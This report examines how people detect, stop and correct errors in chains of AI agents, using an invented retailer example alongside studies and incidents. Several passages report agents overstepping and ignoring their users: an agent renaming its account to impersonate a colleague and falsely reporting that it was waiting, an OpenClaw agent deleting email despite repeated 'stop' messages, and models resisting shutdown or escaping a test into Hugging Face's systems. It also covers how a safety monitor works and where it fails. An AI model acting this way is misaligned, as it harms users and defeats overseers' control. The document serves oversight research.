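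Steps after an error can look wrong only because they inherit it. *FALAT* (2026), another method of this kind, therefore instructs its model to treat a step as a "downstream carrier" if the step it depends on is already corrupted. Other steps, such as the retailer's freight booking, inherit an error but still look valid. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled mistakes can distort test scores for such methods, and it measures accuracy against a baseline that uses position alone. It also cites studies that cast doubt on whether a failure usually has a single responsible step.

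That step can be defined in more than one way. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. For the retailer, this is the supplier's acceptance of the order, because until then somebody could still have caught the mistake. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, it is the forecast, because correcting it would have prevented everything else. Staff need to know both steps, because they must correct the forecast and reversal starts to cost money once the supplier accepts.

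The proof also compares only returns to different points in time. Suppose the ordering agent correctly ordered batteries on Wednesday, after the supplier had accepted the wrong order. Returning to the moment before the wrong order would also undo the battery order, while dependency tracing would leave it in place. The rule therefore gives the lowest cost of reversal among returns to an earlier moment, but undoing only the affected steps can cost less.

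The assumption about compensation can fail as well. Zhai and colleagues mention discounts for compensating several actions together, though none occurred in their benchmark. Such discounts are plausible in commerce, since a supplier might cancel a whole order for free but charge for a change in quantity. Their formula also leaves out time. Cancelling an order on Thursday may cost more than cancelling it on Tuesday, because the supplier has bought materials in between.

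### What the retailer would pay

The following figures are invented for illustration. They show the total cost of an override at six moments, assuming that staff choose the cheapest remedy still available.

| Latest event before the override | What changes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the forecast | Staff correct the figure | $0 |
| The supplier accepts the order | $10,000 cancellation fee for the 5,000 surplus units | $10,000 |
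| The carrier confirms the booking | $2,000 to release the surplus space | $12,000 |
| 300 customers buy at $5 below the normal price | $1,500 in lost revenue | $13,500 |
| The advertisements run | $4,000 for advertising | $17,500 |
| The goods ship | The surplus loses $25,000 and its freight costs $6,000, in place of the two fees | $36,500 |

The cost of reversal rises in jumps because it depends on what other people can already rely on. Between the forecast and the supplier's acceptance, the ordering agent may redraft the order many times, and staff can still delete everything for free. The supplier's acceptance message then raises the cost to $10,000. The discounted sales are a partial exception because each sale is a small commitment that adds $5, so the cost climbs gradually while the lower price stays on the website.

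The largest jump in cost, $19,000, comes when the supplier ships the goods. The retailer can then no longer cancel for a fee, so it pays $31,000 for surplus stock and freight instead of $12,000 in fees. The retailer's software makes no new decision at this point, so counting the automated steps since the error would give a poor estimate of the cost. Stopping the chain after the advertising would not prevent the jump, because the supplier would still ship the goods unless someone cancelled the order.

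### When correcting forward is cheaper

Reversing an effect makes financial sense only if compensation and discarded work cost less than leaving the effect in place and repairing the harm. Before the goods ship, the retailer can cancel the surplus order and its freight for $12,000 or keep both at a cost of $31,000, so it should cancel. But if the product sells steadily all year, the retailer might lose only $1 on each surplus unit. Keeping the order would then cost $11,000 ($5,000 in losses on the units plus $6,000 for freight), which is $1,000 less than cancelling. The two choices would cost the same if the retailer lost $1.20 per unit.

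The best way to handle one step can also depend on what has happened at another. The price cut was a mistake while the retailer could still cancel the surplus. Once 5,000 extra units are on their way, a lower price may be the best way to sell them, and the advertising may help. Staff who automatically restored the old price at that point could increase the loss.

StreamBench offers some evidence on when agents can correct forward. Zhai and colleagues found that when the user only added a requirement, an agent that continued without undoing anything scored 3.63, against 3.60 for one that followed the rollback rule. When the user imposed a restriction, such as a lower budget, the agent that continued scored 1.92, against 2.72 for the one that followed the rule. Continuing works well when the earlier steps are incomplete but badly when they contradict what the user now wants. If the retailer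 had ordered too few units, for example, it could place a second order and leave the first alone.

These sums include only the retailer's costs. A $10,000 fee may not cover the materials the supplier has already bought, in which case the retailer's cheapest override leaves the supplier with part of the loss.

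## Do people notice the error before it spreads?

The retailer can override the wrong forecast for free only if someone finds it before the supplier accepts the order. The cost of an override therefore depends heavily on the detection delay, which is the time or number of steps before someone recognises an error. Most research on whether people recognise automated errors covers single recommendations, where a person sees one output and decides whether to follow it.

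### Overriding a single recommendation

Some of the best field evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of suspected maltreatment need an investigation, and a computer gives each report a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) adds that, after the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the cases screeners selected went on to receive services.

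Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in another US county. For a random selection of reported families, teams of about five social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of removal to foster care. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent without increasing the number of families investigated. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to information the score left out, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this comparison rests on modelling because, for legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm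 made the decisions.

Overrides can also make outcomes worse. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky risk tool meant to free more defendants before trial. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities grew, and the number of releases did not rise. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, call screeners' discretion narrowed a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations.

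Whether a person notices an error may depend on what they know and how well they use it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which only some made better decisions than the algorithm. The researchers then trained a model on additional facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. These facts helped predict the better judges' decisions but not the others', which suggests that the better judges were picking out relevant information the algorithm lacked.

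A right to override therefore guarantees little. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) criticises policies that assume people can perform this kind of oversight. It cites the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing provided judges keep their discretion. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation gives someone responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it.

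### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. A clinician commits an error of commission by following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alarm.

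*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
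|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and decided how often they would be wrong.

Other studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

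*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison did not measure whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, which they could miss even without copying its assessments.

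### What a chain hides from the reviewer

The radiologists could look at the mammogram, but the retailer's employee who checks the freight booking would have to look up both the forecast and the past sales to find the error. If people defer more when checking is harder, automation bias should be stronger at the end of a chain than at the start, although none of these studies tested this directly.

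A chain also passes estimates along as if they were facts. The forecasting model may have stored a margin of error with its estimate, but the order contains only the number 6,000, so the freight agent has no reason to treat it as uncertain.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how this happened in an agent's run at a simulated software company:

1. The agent's task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server.
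2. Instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, the agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
3. It sent its question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

Anyone who read any of those 81 reports would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague. Two observations in the log contradicted the agent's belief that it had asked Turner, but the agent never used them.

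### Ninety-five failed runs

The same paper examines how common this pattern is, using 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most tasks were question answering or programming. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest error that led to the final failure and traced it to the symptom, the step at which the system gave its failing answer or stopped.

In the 88 runs for which the researchers calculated positions, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between error and symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run with both median values, the error would enter at step 18 and the symptom would appear at step 85. Most real runs were shorter, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest gap was 126 steps.

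Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information were the largest group of errors, at 42 percent. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as a fact that an agent had never looked up. Agents usually accepted and reported a fabricated fact within a few turns. Misread observations tended to spread further before anything visibly went wrong.

The logs often contained the means to catch the error:

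| What happened in the 95 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the symptom | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 (31%) |
| The system responded, usually by planning again or retrying | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty state | 4 |
| The response removed all of it | 0 |

In 88 percent of the runs with contrary evidence, an agent had the evidence in its input and carried on anyway. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it without changing course. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When a system detected that it was stuck in a loop, it typically chose a different action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another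 form.

Most of these failures would not have looked like failures to someone waiting for the result, because the system still gave an answer. It gave a wrong answer in 72 of the 95 runs and no answer in the other 23. A text search of all 58 logs from the system Magentic-One showed that a content filter had crashed 26 of the runs, and in 25 of those the harness then printed an answer that no agent had produced.

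The study includes only runs that failed, which weakens its finding that no response removed the faulty state. If an agent noticed an error, removed it and finished the task, its run would not be in the sample, so the study can't measure how often detection works, though it does show how detection fails.

Its other weak point is the annotation. A language model, Claude, read each log in full and filled in the records, and no human has yet checked a sample of them. Claude had access to each run's outcome, so its records may overstate how obvious the evidence was at the time. Earlier human labels give some support to the error locations, which were within one step of the human label in 59 percent of the 88 runs. Where they differed by more, Claude usually placed the error earlier.

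The agents also came from collections published in 2025, and current agents may well use contrary evidence better. No people took part in the runs. A person reading the same log might have noticed the evidence the agents overlooked, but usage data suggest that few people read such logs.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably for safe commands. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

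Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product, an automated check that would replace most of the requests. Even so, a check that misses this many clearly dangerous commands offers little protection.

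*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code and reviewing actions are separate checks, because a command can delete data or send a message without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble finding such an effect later.

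Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show what caused the difference.

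### How often people interrupt

Besides withholding approval, users can catch an error by interrupting the agent or by objecting after it finishes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. After about 46 percent of their requests, they objected to what the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

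These users were paying attention, but mostly to finished work. That is fine when a turn takes 20 seconds, about the median, and changes only files that the user can restore. But one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or longer. If an agent sends an order in the second minute of such a turn, a user who objects at the end is too late to prevent it.

Users can object often and still miss important errors. They objected about as often when the agent wrote almost all of the code as when they wrote it themselves. Yet the agent-written code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Users probably notice a broken button sooner than a flaw that lets a stranger read the database.

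People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's data on Claude Code. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

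That may be right, but the same figures could also mean that users had become careless. An agent that no longer waits for approval gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and the data do not show how many errors went unnoticed. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave their agents more freedom took other precautions to make up for it, and found none. These developers approved more actions without close review when the agent did ask, and used no more safeguards than others.

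### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation. But the system fails mainly in rare and difficult cases, which demand the most skill and awareness from the operator.

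The paper applies this to agents in three steps. People who delegate a task stop doing the things that would let them judge the result, such as looking for evidence and considering alternatives. They then rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Finally, AI developers may use people's approvals as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could teach agents to sound confident, which would make errors even harder to notice.

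The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since the testers' performance fell within a single session. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study with a coding agent based on the older model GPT-4.1, found that agents improve productivity but harm understanding. The position paper's evidence for the slower loss of skill comes from self-reports and research into other tasks, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility and does not show that it has happened.

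One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. It also argues that people probably can't adapt fast enough while agents keep changing. The first point seems stronger for chains, because a person can reread a document but may have only seconds to consider an order before it goes out.

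### Can better tools or experience compensate?

Better interfaces are a more promising answer, and the paper accepts that they are necessary. But it cautions that they will not eliminate fatigue in long sessions, and that explanations still have to be read attentively. Its proposed measures include breaks, regular practice without AI, and known errors that an employer plants in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses a planted error is due for a rest or more training. Planted errors would also let employers measure directly whether reviewers notice errors, which they cannot do with approval rates.

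Whether people notice an error seems to depend partly on what the interface directs them to look at. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests something similar. A buyer who would approve a command to update an order table might well object to a plan to buy six times the usual quantity. In 56 of the 95 failed agent runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so someone who read those closely could have caught some of the errors near their source.

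Asking people to check everything works badly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or on mistakes they expected the system to make.

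Experience helps only partly. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. Experience with agents also differs from experience with the task. Someone who has run 750 coding sessions may know well how an agent tends to fail, but a buyer can't use that knowledge to work out how many units the shop usually sells.

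In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6 percent, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, but real errors are often less obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

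A check of this kind also looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, but an error in a chain can produce actions that are neither. The version Anthropic described reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results the agent's tools return. Anthropic removes those results so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot influence the check. The check therefore cannot distinguish a job number that an agent found in a database from one it made up. It would probably let the retailer's order through, because the ordering agent has permission to order and 6,000 is a valid quantity.

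Annotations in the study of failed runs suggest that an independent judge with access to the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, compared with 31 for human review. These are estimates, since nobody reran the agents with a judge in place. The paper also cites research in which a verifier added little when it had only the information the original agent had used. A second model checking the retailer's order would therefore need the past sales figures as well as the forecast.

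## Can a person stop a running chain in time?

A buyer who notices the retailer's wrong forecast has to halt five programs before the next commitment. If the buyer is too late to prevent that one, halting the programs may still prevent later ones.

### The four parts of a stop

The time from an error to an effective stop has four parts:

- Noticing (*n*) is the detection delay.
- Deciding (*d*) lasts until that person concludes that the chain must stop, and includes any wait for permission.
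- Reaching the control (*r*) is the time it takes to find and use a button, command or computer that can stop the chain.
- Spreading (*s*) lasts until the stop has taken effect in every running process and every queued action.

A stop prevents a particular commitment only if *n* + *d* + *r* + *s* < *c*, where *c* is the time from the error to that commitment.

Suppose the retailer's chain runs in a single morning. The model saves the wrong forecast at 9:00, the supplier's software accepts the order at 9:10, the carrier confirms the freight at 9:20, and the lower price appears on the website at 9:30. The buyer notices the order at 9:06, spends two minutes checking past sales, and needs three more to find a colleague who has access to the programs. The programs halt a minute later, at 9:12, which is two minutes too late to stop the order but early enough to prevent the freight booking and the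 price cut. With a stop button, the buyer would have prevented the order as well.

The spreading time is easy to overlook. If the colleague halts only the ordering agent, the freight agent will still read the accepted order and book the space at 9:20.

An early warning can reduce the time it takes to stop a chain. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) cites a monitor that flagged most violations by agents three to four steps before they happened. But an agent may take a step every few seconds, so such a warning is probably more useful for triggering an automatic pause than for alerting a person who must first read the log.

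Deciding to intervene can take longer than every other step, even when the control is a marked button within reach. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator caught a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference. Trained people can also fail to intervene. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so every time.

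How far a stop command spreads depends on the harness. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. According to its documentation, stopping a run also stops the agents it started, and any agents those started in turn, but not unrelated runs or queues. This suits a user who wants other work to continue, but someone who needs to stop everything has to know what the software treats as unrelated.

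### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an OpenClaw agent that was clearing out her email. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about it and described her screenshot of the chat. The sequence was roughly as follows:

1. Yue tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it waited for her approval as instructed.
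2. She then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier part of the agent's context to make room. The instruction to wait did not survive.
4. The agent began to delete emails in bulk. A comment in one of its commands announced a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep.
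5. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on.
6. She ran to the Mac mini on which the agent was running and ended its processes by hand.

Yue decided quickly, giving her first order to stop a minute after her question. She then spent at least two more minutes sending messages that did not work, and had to run to another computer to find a working control.

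Yue may have had a working control on her phone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw, so the harness would have ended the run without any input from the model. Yue had typed longer phrases. A trial version of OpenClaw (2026) released within days of her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the added phrases suggest a connection.

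The current list in OpenClaw's help pages includes all three orders she sent, but the phrase must still be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so the harness would presumably pass it to the model as ordinary text. Someone in a hurry may not remember which wording works.

Sources disagree about what Yue lost. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, write that the agent had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails by the time she stopped it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, puts the number in the hundreds. The entry in the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a researcher who said the agent deleted the "entire inbox",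 but he refers to "a few lost emails" himself.

It is also unclear whether Yue could have recovered the emails. The agent's commands in the screenshot refer to putting emails in the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days. If the agent did nothing more, she could have restored them, and "irreversibly" would be wrong.

### Why a message to the model is a weak stop

A stop message works only if the harness gives it to the model before the next action, and the model interprets it as an order to stop and complies in its next output. It is unclear which of these steps failed in Yue's case.

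Perez explains that other stops are more reliable because the model only writes a request to delete an email, and the harness carries it out. The harness is ordinary software, so a person can halt it, for example by ending the process or closing the account, whatever text the model produces next.

| Kind of stop | What it acts on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | The text that the model reads | Everything, if the model misses or misjudges the message |
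| Stop command to the harness | The current run | Other runs and queues outside the command's scope |
| Ending the process | The program on one computer | Programs on other computers, and requests already sent |
| Withdrawing credentials | The agent's access to an account or service | Actions through other accounts, and jobs that the service has already accepted |

None of these stops undoes an order that the supplier has already accepted.

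Yue's instruction to wait had the same weakness as her stop messages, because both were just text for the model to read. Tom's Hardware points out that an instruction in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction, and the agent added one afterwards. But the model could still misjudge an instruction stored there. If the agent's account had let it read emails but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

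Messages are also a poor control because a model may misidentify the sender. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, which is another reason to put the control outside the model.

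### Failed stops in 695 incidents

Yue's case is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues analysed to find out how interactions between people and AI agents break down. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for agent products, tags and words in titles, removed duplicates, and were left with 950 candidates. They then checked each candidate against its sources and excluded 255, for example because no deployed agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong.

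They then derived 12 types of failure from the incidents, and an incident could belong to several. They also coded how independently the system was working in each one. In 453 incidents, a person was involved in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents separately and agreed well.

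Three of the types concern stopping:

| Type of failure | Incidents | With a person involved at each contribution | With the system in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, but this did not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |

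The clearest pattern is in the second row, where a missing chance to intervene was part of 22 percent of the incidents in which the system took the lead, but only 1 percent of the others. In the sum above, *c* was too small for any human to respond. For example, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

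Failed attempts to stop the system were about equally common in both groups, at 6 and 7 percent, but their consequences differed. When a person was involved throughout, the system was typically a chatbot that kept producing unwanted text. In the other group, effects accumulated while people tried to stop the system. For example, an Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake despite staff efforts to stop it.

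When people regained control, they usually did so from outside the conversation with the agent. Yue had to use a second computer. When a German man's Alexa speaker started playing loud music at two in the morning, he could not stop it from his phone, and the police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

These counts cover publicly reported failures. If a user stops an agent in time, there is rarely anything to report, so they don't measure how often stops succeed. The incidents in which the system took the lead are mostly more recent, so some of the difference between the groups may come from changes in products or in what journalists cover.

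### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined more broadly whether anything stopped the AI system, using only the AI Incident Database. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code 1,400 incidents under fixed rules. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure set in advance and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80 percent), nothing stopped the system.

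For each of these cases, he recorded whether a stop had been available and, if not, whether people lacked the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use it. He coded no case as impossible to stop even in principle. The table compares all incidents with those that involved agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. The first two counts for agentic systems were calculated from his percentages and totals.

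| Outcome | All incidents | Agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 38 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 47 |
| Authority was missing | 506 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 126 | 30 |
| Total | 1,213 | 120 |

The 80 percent figure is weak evidence about whether a person can stop a running chain in time. Most of the incidents involved tools that do not act by themselves, and many of the harms were deepfakes or other false information. Once someone has published a deepfake, there may be no running process to interrupt. The count of stops also includes some that came long after the harm began, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs that worked in real time. The others came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

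In the agentic systems, which are more relevant here, people by contrast more often lacked the technology to stop the system than the authority. But 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to draw conclusions about chains like the retailer's. The most common problem in agentic systems, with 47 cases, was that nobody used an available stop. Better controls would not have been enough in those cases, because someone also had to notice the problem and decide to act.

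The finding that authority was usually missing depends partly on Perez's rule of coding harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, although he also recorded that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible. The two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases, and there is no measure of how often their answers matched on what was missing. Their answers on what had stopped the system matched in 80 percent of cases, so the overall share of incidents without a stop is more reliable.

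### When halting is dangerous

Even a stop that works can do damage. Perez compares four kinds of system to show how the problem changes:

| System | Who can stop it | What an abrupt or partial halt can do |
|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anyone present | Riders may fall. |
| Process plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Heat and pressure may cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. |
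| Railway | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond | A following train may collide with the stopped one. |
| Agentic AI | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part | Other parts may keep running, and tasks may remain half-finished. |

Operators of a process plant shut it down in a fixed order that ends in a defined safe state. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

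On modern trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver rather than applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This only works if passengers know that someone has received the signal. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Yue likewise saw no sign that her messages were having any effect.

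A stopped system also has to stay safe after people leave it. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The train was still at rest when they finished, but the air pressure then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

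Agentic AI poses a further difficulty, according to Perez, because no single party controls the whole system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A company can block an agent from its own systems in this way but may be unable to stop it elsewhere.

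An agent that stops can also leave scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and someone has to deal with each of them. If the retailer's staff cut off all five programs just after the supplier accepts the order, the supplier will have 6,000 units ready and no carrier will collect them. A program that stops halfway through a stock transfer may have removed goods from one warehouse's records without adding them to the other's.

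The retailer therefore needs to define a safe state before anything goes wrong. The definition might require that no program can send a new order, payment or message, that each stock transfer is either complete or fully withdrawn, and that staff receive a list of open commitments with the next deadline for each. Some work should continue during the stop, such as a cancellation a program has already begun. Few organisations can take such a definition from the law, because none of the AI rules Perez surveyed specifies what a safe halt requires.

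### Correcting the agent instead

Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between letting an agent run and switching it off. One option is to correct the agent while it works. This keeps the useful steps and avoids some of the damage of an abrupt halt, but the agent has to understand the correction and apply it to everything it has already done.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 web tasks such as finding a route on a map or shopping online. A language model rewrote each request so that the agent started with an incomplete or incorrect version, and a later message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. By default, the message arrived once the agent had taken 60 percent as many actions as in an earlier, uninterrupted run.

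The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55 percent) after a message added a requirement. Without the message, it met the full requirement in 22. It completed 89 tasks after a message corrected a mistake, compared with four without the correction. The other models completed between 23 and 44 percent of the tasks after a requirement was added. Newer models have since superseded all six, so these success rates are out of date.

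The comparison runs never received the missing information, so these results do not show whether the model failed to absorb the correction or could not have done the task anyway. The benchmark is also easier in one respect than correcting a faulty chain, because the messages did not invalidate the agent's earlier progress and the agent had no accepted orders to cancel.

Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so in these tests, at least, a user who saw no sign of the correction by then had little reason to keep waiting.

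A user who corrects an agent should check that it has applied the correction. In one test, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a place called Randyland. In one run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In another, it changed the field and recalculated before answering. The retailer's ordering agent could make the same mistake if it acknowledged a corrected forecast of 1,000 units but left 6,000 in the draft order.

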